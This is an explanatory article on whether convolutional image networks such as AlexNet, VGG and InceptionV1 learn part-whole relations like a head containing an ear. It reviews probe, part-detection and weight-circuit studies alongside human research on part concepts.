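# Do convolutional networks relate parts to wholes as people expect, for example a head and its ear?

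## What would it mean for a network to encode that a head contains an ear?

A convolutional network (ConvNet, or CNN) is a neural network for images whose layers slide small learned filters across the picture. Engineers usually train one on photographs that each carry a single label, such as "corgi" or "school bus", until it can name the objects in new photographs. People who see such a network recognize dogs tend to assume it has also learned that a dog has a head, and that the head has ears, eyes and a snout in their usual places. That assumption may be right, but it is hard to check because the claim that a network encodes "a head contains an ear" can mean several things, and each needs its own experiment. Most of the direct tests used networks from the AlexNet (2012), VGG (2014), Inception (2014) and ResNet (2015) families, or object detectors built on them.

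### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. A filter is a much smaller grid, often three by three. The network lays the filter over one patch of the photograph, multiplies each pair of numbers, adds up the products and moves on to the next patch. Suppose a filter has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Over a patch that goes from dark (0) on the left to bright (1) on the right, the sum is 3. Over an evenly lit patch it is 0, so this filter picks out one kind of vertical edge. Its output is a channel, whose feature map shows where in the image the filter responds. Most ConvNets then set any negative sum to zero.

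Each layer after the first applies its filters to the feature maps of the layer before it. AlexNet has eight layers of learned weights, and the widely used ResNet-50 has fifty. A filter beyond the first layer usually covers all the channels in the layer below. If there are 256 channels, a three-by-three filter has 2,304 weights, one for each channel at each of nine positions. These weights could encode a part relation. For example, a filter that responds to dog heads might have large positive weights on an eye channel in its upper row and on a snout channel in its lower row. The network would have to learn such a filter in training, because nobody designs it by hand.

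The receptive field of a unit (one filter at one position) is the region of the input image that can affect it. With three-by-three filters that move one pixel at a time, a first-layer unit has a receptive field of 3 by 3 pixels, a second-layer unit 5 by 5 and a third-layer unit 7 by 7. Shrinking the feature maps between layers makes receptive fields grow faster. A unit whose receptive field is smaller than a dog's head cannot relate the ear to the snout. Late in the network, the receptive field can cover the whole photograph, so a unit that seems to respond to ears may be using information from the rest of the dog or the background.

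Training starts from random weights. The network gives each photograph a score for every category, and the training procedure adjusts all the weights slightly to raise the score of the labelled category. The photographs usually come from ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories and labels only whole objects. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that fifty annotators spent some 8,000 hours outlining parts by hand, for a dataset that covers only 100 images in each category. A network trained on the original labels is not trained to identify ears. If it has a signal for them, that is probably because ears helped to tell one category from another.

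### Finding a part inside the network

One common tool for finding a part is the concept probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations (the numbers its units output) to detect a human concept such as "ear". The standard probe is linear. Training finds a list of weights v and an offset b, and the probe counts the concept as present when z · v + b > 0, where z is the list of activations for one image. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes on a late layer of a ResNet-50 for 148 types of object, using 50 images with the object and 50 without it for each probe. On new images, the probes were right 81 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

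They then trained a second set of probes on images that didn't contain the object at all. For "horse", they collected horseless pictures that the first probe had mistaken for horses, and trained a new probe with those pictures labelled as horses. Across the 148 concepts, the new probes still reached 74 per cent accuracy, keeping 24 of the standard probes' 31-point advantage over guessing. The two sets of weights also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction. For comparison, the similarity between the probes for sink and toilet, which are found in the same room, was 0.44. Much of an ordinary probe's accuracy can therefore come from whatever tends to accompany the object. This problem is probably worse for ears than for horses, since an ear seldom appears in a photograph without a head, and a probe could score well on "ear" by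 detecting heads.

Checking location is a stricter test. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two regions share, divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a person draws a box of 10 by 10 pixels around an ear, and a detector outputs a box of the same size, shifted 5 pixels to the right. The boxes share 50 pixels and together cover 150, so the IoU is 0.33. If the shift is only 3 pixels, they share 70 and cover 130, so the IoU is 0.54. *Objects as context for detecting their semantic parts* (2017) counts a part detection as correct only if the IoU is above 0.5, so the first box fails and the second passes. Small parts are harder to detect correctly under this rule, because an error of a few pixels can make a detection fail.

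IoU does not measure parthood. An ear of 100 pixels inside a head of 2,000 has an IoU of only 0.05 with that head, although every pixel of the ear lies within it. *SPIN* (Myers-Dean, Reynolds and colleagues, 2024), a collection of images with outlines for objects, parts and parts of parts, therefore adds a containment score, which is the shared area divided by the area of the supposed part. The score is 1 for the ear in the head and 0.05 for the head in the ear. Like parthood, containment depends on which region is taken as the part, whereas IoU is the same either way.

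### What people expect of heads and ears

People readily think of parts when they describe things at the level of "chair" or "bird". Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, examined the attributes people listed for various categories and counted an attribute as a part mainly if it fitted the phrase "has a", as in "a dog has a leg". For everyday objects, after judges had corrected the lists, parts made up 20 per cent of the attributes of general categories such as furniture, 64 per cent at the level of chair, and 60 per cent for specific kinds such as kitchen chair. For animals and plants, the shares at the same three levels were 40, 52 and 38 per cent.

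In these lists, people named parts such as seats, engines and wheels, but hardly ever the parts of those parts. The experimenters' instructions gave ears as an example of a part of an elephant, without mentioning the head. These norms therefore support "a dog has ears" more directly than "a head has ears", and researchers who want a human standard for the second statement have to ask people about it separately.

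People consider some parts of an object better examples of parts than others. Tversky and Hemenway had students rate parts from 1 (a very good part) to 7 (not a good one). The keys of a piano scored 1.1, the seat of a chair 1.6 and the buttons on a chair 5.9. The good parts tended to be both easy to see and important to the object's function. Raters agreed moderately, with correlations between .21 and .66 depending on the object. Since people's expectations about parts come in degrees, a fair comparison with a network should allow for degrees too.

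Tversky and Hemenway proposed that parts explain why the middle level of naming is special in so many tasks. Murphy (1991) replied that categories at that level are informative and distinctive in general, and that parts may accompany this advantage without causing it. The same question of whether parts cause an effect or only accompany it arises with networks. Murphy also pointed out that different animals have "heads", "tails" and "legs", but these parts differ from one animal to another, so a bird with a cat's legs would look wrong. A network might likewise have one signal for pointed ears and another for floppy ones, but none that covers all ears.

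People use "part of" loosely. In *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations*, Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann (1987) distinguished six uses by whether the part has a set place that serves its function, whether it is the same kind of thing as the whole, and whether it could in principle be removed.

| Kind of relation | Example | Set place and function | Same sort as the whole | Separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
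| Component of an object | handle, cup | yes | no | yes |
| Member of a collection | tree, forest | no | no | yes |
| Portion of a mass | slice, pie | no | yes | yes |
| Stuff of an object | steel, bike | no | no | no |
| Feature of an activity | paying, shopping | yes | no | no |
| Place in an area | Everglades, Florida | no | yes | no |

An ear and a head fall in the first row. In a later study by Chaffin, Herrmann and Winston (1988), people sorted examples themselves, and their sorting gave a finer division, with eight types of part-whole relation alone. The component type was still among them, with car and wheel as its example.

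The kind of part-whole relation affects which inferences people accept. A finger is part of a hand and the hand is part of a body, so the finger is part of the body. But if Simpson's arm is part of Simpson and Simpson is part of the philosophy department, people don't conclude that the arm is part of the department. Winston and colleagues attribute such failures to a switch between kinds of relation, here from component to member. An ear is a component of a head and the head is a component of a dog, so a person who accepts both steps should accept that the ear is part of the dog.

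Winston and colleagues also distinguish parthood from similar relations that a network could easily confuse with it. An earring is attached to an ear but is not part of it, and wine in a cooler is inside the cooler but is not part of it. A tennis ball in a dog's mouth would get as high a containment score as an ear.

### Part of, kind of, and the two directions

A corgi is a dog; an ear is part of a head. In English the two relations are hard to mix up, and no one says that a robin is part of a bird. Inside a network they can look alike, because a corgi signal should come with a dog signal just as an ear signal should come with a head signal. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, measure such pairs with a simple formula:

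P(parent active | child active),

the share of images with an active child feature on which the parent feature is active too. Their features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features drawn from a large learned dictionary. The hierarchies they have in mind take in "tennis is a sport" along with a tennis racket as one aspect of tennis. A high score for corgi and dog and an equally high score for ear and head would leave open which relation holds in which pair. Regions can help here. The corgi and the dog fill the same pixels, so their IoU is close to 1, while the ear fills a corner of the head. One can also hide an ear and keep the head, but hiding the corgi hides the dog.

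The part relation also has two directions, which can hold at different rates. In a set of 1,000 animal photographs, 800 might show a head and 600 at least one ear, always together with the head. "An ear belongs to a head" then holds in all 600 photographs that show an ear, while "a head has an ear" holds in 600 of the 800 that show a head, or 75 per cent. Grandien and colleagues also measure this second direction, as how often at least one child is active when the parent is. Researchers who report a single figure for "the head–ear relation" need to specify which direction they counted.

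Both statements are defaults. A hat or blanket can cover the ears, and a head in profile may show only one. Myers-Dean and colleagues note how much the viewing angle changes which parts are visible. In their examples, a go-cart seen from the front shows two tires and no windows, while a bus seen from the front right shows its windscreen, windows and tires. Their annotators outlined only the parts they could locate, so such labels leave out parts that the object has but the image hides. Conversely, a tight crop can show an ear and almost none of the head.

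Birds have heads and can hear, but they have no external ears. *The Avian Head Induces Cues for Sound Localization in Elevation* (Schnyder, Vanderelst and colleagues, 2014) showed that the shape of a bird's head can supply the cues to how high up a sound comes from, which one might expect an outer ear to give. PASCAL-Part, a widely used set of part labels, grew out of the outlines that Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues (2014) drew for six kinds of animal in *Detect What You Can*. In the version listed in *OV-PARTS* (2023), cats, cows, dogs, horses, sheep and people have ears, but birds do not. The same list gives trains a "head". A network that predicted an ear for everything with a head would be wrong about birds and trains, so a loose tie between head and ear may be the correct thing to learn from a mixed set of photographs.

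Winston and colleagues, following the linguist D. A. Cruse, distinguish between normal and optional parts. Fingers are normal parts of a hand, so a hand without them has a defect. A refrigerator is an optional part of a kitchen. Ears are normal parts of a dog's head, so a dog that appears earless in a photograph may have an injury, but far more often the camera angle hides its ears.

Part labels depend on which parts people choose to mark. The volunteers whom Li and colleagues consulted thought head, body, foot and tail were enough for most four-legged animals, and added horns for the ram. Where two parts overlap, the dataset records which one includes the other, such as a head that includes a horn. It has 317 such inclusions across 201 categories. But for most of its four-legged animals, the ear has no label of its own and its pixels are labeled as head, so these labels can't be used to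 test whether a network encodes that the head contains the ear.

### Five things "encode" can mean

The weakest claim is presence, meaning that the network carries a signal that tracks the part. A probe for ears, or a channel whose feature map overlaps with ears outlined by hand, would be evidence of presence, though such evidence can mislead, as when a horse probe responds to images without horses. Presence concerns one concept at a time, so a network could have excellent signals for both ears and heads without encoding any relation between them.

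Co-activation means that the signals for part and whole tend to occur on the same images. The conditional shares above measure it. Because real heads have ears, a good head detector and a good ear detector will co-activate even if neither affects the other, so co-activation in photographs partly reflects animal anatomy.

Dependence means that the signal for the part causes the signal for the whole to rise, which ordinary photographs cannot establish. Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) make the general argument in *MindSet*, which presents 30 image collections for testing networks against findings in psychology. When images contain several cues to an object's identity, a network can predict human or brain responses well while relying on a different cue, such as texture where people use shape. They cite work by Malhotra and Bowers in which a well-known benchmark's predictions for two visual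 areas of the brain rested largely on the backgrounds of the pictures. They recommend changing one factor while keeping the rest constant.

Researchers can remove an ear by painting it out of the photograph or by setting the ear channel inside the network to zero. Painting it out also changes the outline of the head and may leave an odd patch, so other signals change along with the ear's. Setting the channel to zero avoids this only if the channel represents ears and nothing else.

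A network encodes arrangement when its signal for the whole depends on where the parts are, as well as on whether they are present. *SynDaCaTE* (2025), a synthetic dataset for studying parts and wholes, describes each part by a class, such as "ear", and a pose, which covers position, size, rotation and whatever else is needed to draw it. It treats going from an image to its parts and going from the parts to the whole as two separate steps. If only the classes reach the second step, the network has a list of the face's parts but not their layout. Biscione and colleagues note that people are highly sensitive to changes in the relations between parts, so people usually expect the layout to be encoded too.

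Finally, rule consistency means that the network's detections satisfy a written statement such as "body parts belong to a person", which researchers can also put in formal logic. A network can satisfy such rules and still detect parts badly. Myers-Dean and colleagues tested HIPIE, a model that outlines objects, parts and parts of parts from a list of names. A version built on a ResNet-50 located things poorly, yet every smaller part it marked lay entirely within the correct larger part. With a list of specific animal and object names, 94.6 per cent of the pixels it labelled at all three levels had labels that fitted together, but it marked no smaller parts 84 per cent of the time, which left few chances to break a rule.

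Some of these claims imply others. A network can depend on an ear signal only if it has one, so dependence implies presence. Arrangement requires that the whole respond to at least some of its parts. But neither co-activation nor rule consistency implies dependence.

### A toy head unit

A made-up unit with three inputs shows how far the senses can drift apart. Let eye, snout and ear be signals between 0 and 1, and let

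head = max(0, 0.9 eye + 0.8 snout + 0.1 ear − 1.0).

The "max" is the step that turns negative sums into zero, and the 1.0 is a threshold that the evidence has to clear.

| Eye | Snout | Ear | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Co-activation does not show how much a network's head signal depends on the ear. Suppose that every head in the training photographs has a visible ear, and that removing the ear weakens the head signal by an eighth, while removing the eye or the snout eliminates it. The ear signal is active whenever the head signal is, so the co-activation score is perfect. The score for those photographs would stay the same even if the ear's weight were set to zero.

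Despite its small weight, the ear can determine whether there is any head signal at all. If the eye is mostly in shadow, at 0.2, and the snout and ear are at 1, the sum is 0.18 + 0.8 + 0.1 − 1.0 = 0.08. Without the ear, it falls below zero. The ear can also affect a later unit that responds only when the head signal exceeds 0.75, because with the eye fully visible the signal is 0.8 with the ear and 0.7 without it. How much the ear matters therefore depends on the image and on how the rest of the network uses the head signal. An experiment that removes ears only from clear, frontal portraits will tend to find the smallest effect.

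The unit also breaks both rules about heads and ears in sufficiently unusual pictures. When the ear is missing, it still signals a head, which violates "a head has an ear". When the eye and snout are hidden, it signals no head even though the ear input is 1, which violates "an ear belongs to a head". In the ordinary photographs, it would follow both rules.

The numbers are invented, but a head detector could plausibly rely on some parts more than others. AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* quotes a line from *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and colleagues on the inner workings of an image network. The line describes a dog head assembled "from eyes, snout, fur and tongue" and doesn't mention ears. A short list in an introduction is only weak evidence that the weights for ears are small, but the weights can be inspected directly.

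The toy unit ignores layout. If the eye is under the snout and the ear is on the chin, the head signal is still 0.8. A real filter can take layout into account because it has a separate weight for each position. If the eye channel's weight is 0.9 in the upper row and 0 in the lower row, an eye below the snout contributes nothing, so the sum drops to −0.1 and the head signal disappears. Whether training produces position-specific weights like these, or weights that respond to an eye almost anywhere, depends on the photographs and labels. For example, a network trained only to tell dogs from buses may not need to distinguish an upright face from an upside-down one.

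## Do part detectors form in networks trained only to name objects?

Any test of whether a network relates a part to a whole must first check that the network represents both. Researchers found fairly good signals for heads, torsos and wheels in the ConvNets of 2012 to 2015, and much weaker ones for ears and eyes, although those networks were trained without part labels.

### Treating each filter as a part detector

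In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016), Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari tested how well each filter in AlexNet detected each object part, using the part labels in PASCAL-Part as the correct answers. They merged labels such as front-left and back-left wheel and dropped parts that were tiny or had very few examples, which left 105 parts from 16 kinds of object. After the usual training on ImageNet labels, their main network was also trained on boxes around whole objects, so it learned from more than object names.

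They showed the network one object at a time, cropped to its box. They counted each local peak in a filter's feature map as a detection, with the peak's height as the confidence and its receptive field as a first guess at the part's box. In the last convolutional layer, the receptive field covers most of the object, so it is much larger than a part such as an ear. To correct this, they fitted a linear regression for each filter-part pair that moved and resized the box using the peak's position and the nine activations at and around it. They accepted a detection if its IoU with the labelled part was at least 0.4.

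They scored each filter by average precision, which is high when a detector finds many of the parts with few false alarms. Suppose there are two ears to find, and the filter's three strongest detections are, in order, right, wrong and right. The share of detections that are correct is 100 per cent when it finds the first ear and 67 per cent when it finds the second. Its average precision is the mean of the two, about 83 per cent, compared with 100 for a perfect detector.

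The best single filter for each part in the last convolutional layer scored 6.1 on average with the raw receptive fields and 19.0 with the regression.

One filter may detect ears seen from the front and another ears in profile, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also searched for groups of filters whose combined detections worked best. The last convolutional layer has 256 filters, which form far too many groups to test them all, so they used a genetic algorithm. It starts with 200 random groups, then recombines the better ones and makes random changes over 100 rounds. The groups it found had 19 filters on average and raised the mean score to 24.2. The same number of individually best filters scored only 18.8, because those filters tended to detect the same views of a part. Using all 256 filters scored 9.2, because the irrelevant ones added many false alarms.

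### Heads and wheels, but hardly any ears

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as emerging if the best group of filters in the last convolutional layer scored above 30. Of the 105 parts, 34 did. They call this number modest because they had made the test easier by ignoring the background, using photographs from the network's own training set and helping the filters with the regression.

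| Part | Best group, layer 1 | Best group, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cow torso | 43.1 | 78.8 |
| Bicycle wheel | 14.9 | 63.2 |
| Cat head | 16.8 | 59.1 |
| Person head | 6.6 | 58.2 |
| Cow head | 13.3 | 41.7 |
| Horse head | 5.7 | 27.7 |
| Cat ear | 2.5 | 20.3 |
| Horse ear | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| Cat eye | 0.6 | 5.6 |

The first column is a check on the second. A first-layer filter in AlexNet covers 11 by 11 pixels, which is too small an area to recognize a cow's torso, yet it scores 43.1 for one. Cropping puts the torso in roughly the same place in every picture, and the regression can learn that place. The high torso scores are therefore weak evidence of a torso detector. The rise from layer 1 to layer 5 is better evidence, and it is large for cat heads and bicycle wheels. The signal is real but unreliable for cat ears and very weak for horse ears. Even the horse's head falls just short of the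 threshold.

Many of the filter groups failed because they responded where the part was absent. For 71 of the 105 parts, the best group found more than half of the examples but often gave such false alarms. For other parts, including cat eyes and horse ears, even the best group missed most examples.

Why heads and wheels? Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues blacked out each part in the photographs and recorded how far the score for the object fell. Parts that mattered more to the score had better detectors, with a correlation of 0.65, and they concluded that networks learn the parts that help them tell objects apart. But larger parts also had better detectors (0.70) and mattered more when blacked out (0.87). If these relations are roughly linear, the correlation between usefulness and detection for parts of equal size is only

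(0.65 − 0.70 × 0.87) / √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.87²)) ≈ 0.12.

Size may therefore explain most of the pattern, but it can't explain all of it, because wheels and human heads fill only about a fifth of the object and still score around 60.

### The effect of the training task

The same test on other networks shows how much the second round of training contributed. The scores are averages over all 105 parts for the best groups in the last convolutional layer.

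| Network | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | naming objects | 23.2 |
| AlexNet | naming objects, then detecting them | 24.2 |
| AlexNet | detecting objects only, on a small dataset | 18.2 |
| AlexNet | naming scenes | 18.1 |
| VGG-16 | naming objects | 22.1 |
| VGG-16 | naming objects, then detecting them | 26.1 |

An AlexNet trained only to name objects scored within a point of one also trained with boxes marking where the objects are. So part signals, though limited, can form without location information. Training on scenes such as beaches and kitchens produced clearly weaker part signals. Scores also rose with depth in most of these networks. In the AlexNet trained with boxes, they rose from 9.6 in the first layer to 24.2 in the fifth.

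*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) had already reported a similar contrast, based on people's descriptions of units. The network trained on objects had more units tuned to parts, mostly around the fourth convolutional layer, while the one trained on scenes had more units tuned to whole objects. In both networks, units tended to detect components of what the network was trained to label.

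In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated this kind of labelling. They merged several datasets into one with 1,197 concepts, 234 of them parts. For each unit, they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent and compared those places with the outlines of every concept. They then gave the unit the label with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, since two equally large regions with an IoU of 0.04 share only about 8 per cent of their area.

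Even so, few units qualified as part detectors in networks trained on scenes. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives counts for one such network, an AlexNet. Among the units that human raters could interpret, 0, 0, 13, 17 and 16 were tuned to parts in the five convolutional layers, while 114 were tuned to objects in the last layer alone. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a VGG-16 trained on scenes. The network's last convolutional layer had units for 51 kinds of object and 22 parts, compared with 28 and 25 two layers earlier. If later units build objects out of parts, we would expect parts to peak before objects, as they did here, but the counts alone can't show whether the object units use the part units.

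A result from *Network Dissection* supports examining channels individually. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them, chosen so that no information was lost. The number of distinct concepts with a matching channel fell by 80 per cent. If the mixtures were as meaningful as the original channels, the number should have stayed about the same. Training had therefore aligned some concepts with individual channels, even though a later layer could have worked equally well with the mixtures.

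### What people saw in each filter

PASCAL-Part has no label for a car's door handle, so a filter that detected door handles perfectly would fail a test based on those labels. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore ran the converse test on the AlexNet trained on boxes. For each of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer and each of the 16 kinds of object, they highlighted the filter's activations on the ten photographs that activated it most. One of two expert annotators then judged whether the highlighted areas covered the same thing in at least seven of the ten and, if so, named it.

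For each kind of object, an average of 7 per cent of the filters (about 18) responded to a part. Another 3 per cent responded to background such as grass or road, and 10 per cent to something else, including colours, pieces of parts and groups of neighbouring parts. The annotators could identify no consistent subject for about 78 per cent. These figures are approximate, because the two annotators gave the same type of answer on 79 per cent of the questions they both judged.

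The few part filters affected recognition more than their number suggests. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues switched off filters one at a time. For each kind of object, only about nine filters clearly lowered the object's score when switched off, and 40 per cent of those responded to a part. An earlier researcher who looked mainly at influential filters could easily have concluded that the network had many part detectors.

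The annotators also found filters for more of the PASCAL-Part parts than the box test did, 59 against 34 by average precision. They found filters for 29 parts outside the dataset as well, such as a dog's forehead and a bicycle's spokes. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the higher count to the ten photographs, which show only a filter's strongest responses and leave out its misses and false alarms.

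Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, show that the images that activate a unit most strongly can be a misleading guide to what it detects. Of the 60 photographs that most strongly activated one AlexNet unit, 59 showed monarch butterflies. But those 59 were only 5 per cent of the 1,241 monarchs the network named correctly, and the unit did not respond at all to 72 of the others. Units that *Network Dissection* had labelled as bus detectors were not much more selective. Gale and colleagues studied whole objects, but their criticism applies to parts too, and an "ear filter" identified from ten pictures may miss most ears.

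### One filter for several things, several filters for one part

InceptionV1, the 2014 network also known as GoogLeNet, has a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call such units polysemantic. To check whether the unit was responding to something the three have in common, they looked at images that a computer had adjusted, pixel by pixel, to excite it as much as possible. The images contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtle feature common to all three.

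Polysemantic units make part relations hard to identify. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. Because the cat-face unit also responds to car fronts, setting it to zero would remove evidence for both. *Network Dissection* does not show this problem because it keeps only the best label for each unit. Olah and colleagues suspect that polysemantic units arise because the network has more features to represent than units, and so spreads each feature over many units.

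Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a filter that responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. They suggested that the filter might be responding to something all three have in common. A shared feature seems more plausible here than for the InceptionV1 unit, since wheels, legs and paws are all where an object meets the ground. Further tests would be needed to tell whether a filter like this is polysemantic or detects something people have no word for.

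The converse also happens, with one part spread over several filters. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, studied an AlexNet trained only to name objects. For each concept, they learned a weight for every filter in a layer and predicted the concept's region from the weighted sum

Σ wₖ · [aₖ > Tₖ],

where the bracket is 1 if filter k's activation exceeds a high threshold and 0 otherwise. In the last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well as the best single filter for 76 per cent of concepts. Parts did best with about eight filters. With more, accuracy fell, apparently because small parts gave the training too little to go on. For the easier task of saying whether a concept was anywhere in the picture, most types of concept kept improving up to about 50 filters.

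In the network Fong and Vedaldi studied, much of what picks out ears also picks out dogs. Their weights for "ear" had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with those for "dog", about as high as the 0.73 between "horse" and "dog".

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, looked for parts in the activations of all the filters at each position in a layer, without using part labels to find them. They showed cropped photographs of one kind of vehicle at a time to a VGG-16 trained to name objects. They treated the activations at each position as a vector, scaled all the vectors to the same length so that only the proportions between filters counted, and grouped similar vectors with a standard clustering algorithm. They called the clusters "visual concepts" and found between 176 and 257 for each of six kinds of vehicle.

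Wang and colleagues roughly estimated that the patches looked alike for 70 per cent of the clusters, or visual concepts, and 30 per cent of single filters. Together, the visual concepts covered most of a car's surface, while earlier labels had marked only a few points. The researchers then labelled parts more densely, including 35 for cars. Averaged across car parts, the best visual concept for each part had an average precision of 53, compared with 36 for the best single filter. For bicycles, the figures were 83 and 75.

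Each labelled part had several visual concepts, often covering different pieces of it, and many concepts responded to two or three parts that looked alike. One responded to both the side and front windows of cars. Others responded to the sky behind aeroplanes or the railway tracks under trains. Many also depended on the viewing angle. These clusters follow appearance, so they needn't match the parts people name, which also depend on function and position. Wang and colleagues studied vehicles, but the analogous result for animals would be one cluster for pointed ears seen from the front and another for anything dark and triangular.

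This method gives limited evidence about the network, because clustering always returns clusters and the researchers had already sorted and cropped the photographs by kind of object. The results show that the activations contain enough information to separate a wheel from a window, but not that any later filter separates them in the same way.

### When no ear detector turns up

The low score for horse ears is fairly weak evidence that the network has no ear signal, particularly because ears are small. The network may lack one, since training didn't require it if muzzles, legs and coats were enough to identify horses. But feature maps get coarser with depth, so a late filter might respond to the ear and still locate it too imprecisely to pass the IoU test. For cat eyes, the best group of filters scored 12.0 in AlexNet's second layer and only 5.6 in its fifth, so a search restricted to the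 last layer would have missed the better signal.

Alternatively, the ear signal may be spread over many filters. The genetic algorithm pools detections, so it would find the signal if one filter caught some ears and another caught the rest, but would miss it if each filter responded to many things and only their joint activity indicated an ear. Weighted sums such as Fong and Vedaldi's can detect joint activity, but they may rely on the rest of the head.

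The third possibility is that the network divides the head into different parts than people do. Olah and colleagues give floppy-ear detectors as a typical feature of later layers. A filter like that would do badly on a test that includes pointed ears, because it would miss them all. A filter that responds to an ear together with the fur around it would also do badly. In the human test, annotators often named "belly" or "back" where PASCAL-Part has only "torso".

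A network may therefore relate heads to ears even if no ear detector is found. If the ear signal is spread across many units, no single weight will show the relation. If the network has separate signals for different kinds of ear, it may have several relations where people see one.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The 2025 probes of ResNet-50, a ConvNet, by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues concern whole objects, not parts. Two other recent tests concern parts, but in transformers, which cut the image into patches and let each patch use information from all the others. Their results do not carry over directly to ConvNets, where each unit can use only the region of the image inside its receptive field.

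*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) describes a test for vision-language models, which join an image network to a language model. The test uses 2,840 part regions in 567 photographs, with labels such as "dog-head" and "horse-tail", and records how highly the model ranks the right part name at each image patch. As the title suggests, the language model can make up for weak visual signals, so a high rank would not show that the image network had identified the part by itself.

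*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) extracts part concepts from DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without labels. The method leaves DINOv2 unchanged and trains a second system on top of it. For each image, this system selects at most 16 concepts from a dictionary of 1,024 and assigns every location to exactly one of them. In a study of 120 people, participants who had seen examples of a concept picked the matching region in a new image 69 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

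They also tested whether the concepts stay the same across kinds of object. They described each labelled part by the concepts inside it, then found the most similar part in any other image. The two were the same kind of part 79.7 per cent of the time. An older method using the same DINOv2 features reached 79.2 per cent, so the result is probably due mostly to DINOv2. DisParQ scored only 16.3 out of 100 on a measure of whether each concept covers the same part in every image, though this was the best score among the label-free methods.

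These scores come from *PartImageNet* (2021), which has part outlines for 158 ImageNet categories. It excludes photographs in which an awkward angle or an obstruction hid the parts, so the test is easier than ordinary photographs would be. The labels apply to broad groups, such as "quadruped head" for dogs and other four-legged animals. For several of their measures, Pardyl and colleagues match each concept to the labelled part it overlaps most. A concept for ears and a concept for snouts would then both count as "head", so good results on those measures don't establish that DINOv2 has a separate signal for ears.

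## Do the weights build a head detector out of its parts?

An earlier channel can affect a later one only through the weights between layers, so those weights are good evidence of whether a network uses its snout signal to compute its head signal. Researchers have studied them most closely in InceptionV1, where several units for dog heads and cars take input from units for the parts people would expect, in about the right places. But later measurements suggest that the size of a weight is a poor guide to how much the network relies on it.

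### Reading a grid of weights

The weights between two convolutional layers form an array indexed by horizontal position, vertical position, earlier channel and later channel. As Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explain in *Visualizing Weights*, fixing an earlier channel, such as "ear", and a later one, such as "head", leaves a small grid of weights, one for each position of the ear relative to the head unit's centre. An ear at a given position excites the head unit if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

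An invented grid for a head that faces the camera might look like this:

| Position of the ear | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Middle | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Bottom | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Two fully active ear signals add 1.2 to the head unit's sum if they are in the top corners, but subtract 0.8 if they are in the bottom corners, by the chin. If every cell in the grid were 0.4, they would add 0.8 in both cases, so the unit would depend on the ears but not on their position. Averaging the cells in the table would hide this relation, because their mean is only −0.02.

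Interpreting a grid depends on labeling its two channels correctly. In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah discusses an InceptionV1 unit that responds to photographs of dog heads. A snout detector with a large receptive field could also respond this way, as could a detector for a kind of fur found only on heads. An image generated to excite the unit as much as possible showed a snout, eyes and fur in an overall structure, which fits a head detector better. If the unit detected only snouts, a large weight from an earlier snout channel would not show how the network relates snouts to heads.

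Some grids also combine the weights of two steps, because InceptionV1 often reduces the number of channels with a narrow layer before it applies a three-by-three or five-by-five filter. Researchers multiply the two sets of weights and ignore the operation in between, which sets negative sums to zero. Voss and colleagues warn that such shortcuts can hide a relation. If an earlier feature excites a later unit in one context and inhibits it in another, the two effects can cancel out in the product.

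### Dog heads facing left and right

ImageNet includes about a hundred kinds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many units for telling them apart. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dog heads through four layers. Over three of these layers, the network keeps separate units for heads facing left and right, and the two pathways inhibit each other at each step. Both pathways feed into units that respond to a head facing either way, a pattern the paper calls "unioning over cases".

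A simplified version shows what the inhibition does. Let l be the signal for a snout pointing left and r the signal for a snout pointing right, and let

left = max(0, l − r), right = max(0, r − l), head = left + right.

A single snout pointing either way gives a head signal of 1. If snouts pointing both ways are present, the two pathways inhibit each other and the head signal is 0. This is an "exclusive or", and Olah and colleagues report that the real circuit has some properties of this kind. A unit that added l and r would respond twice as strongly to an impossible head with two snouts as to a head with one.

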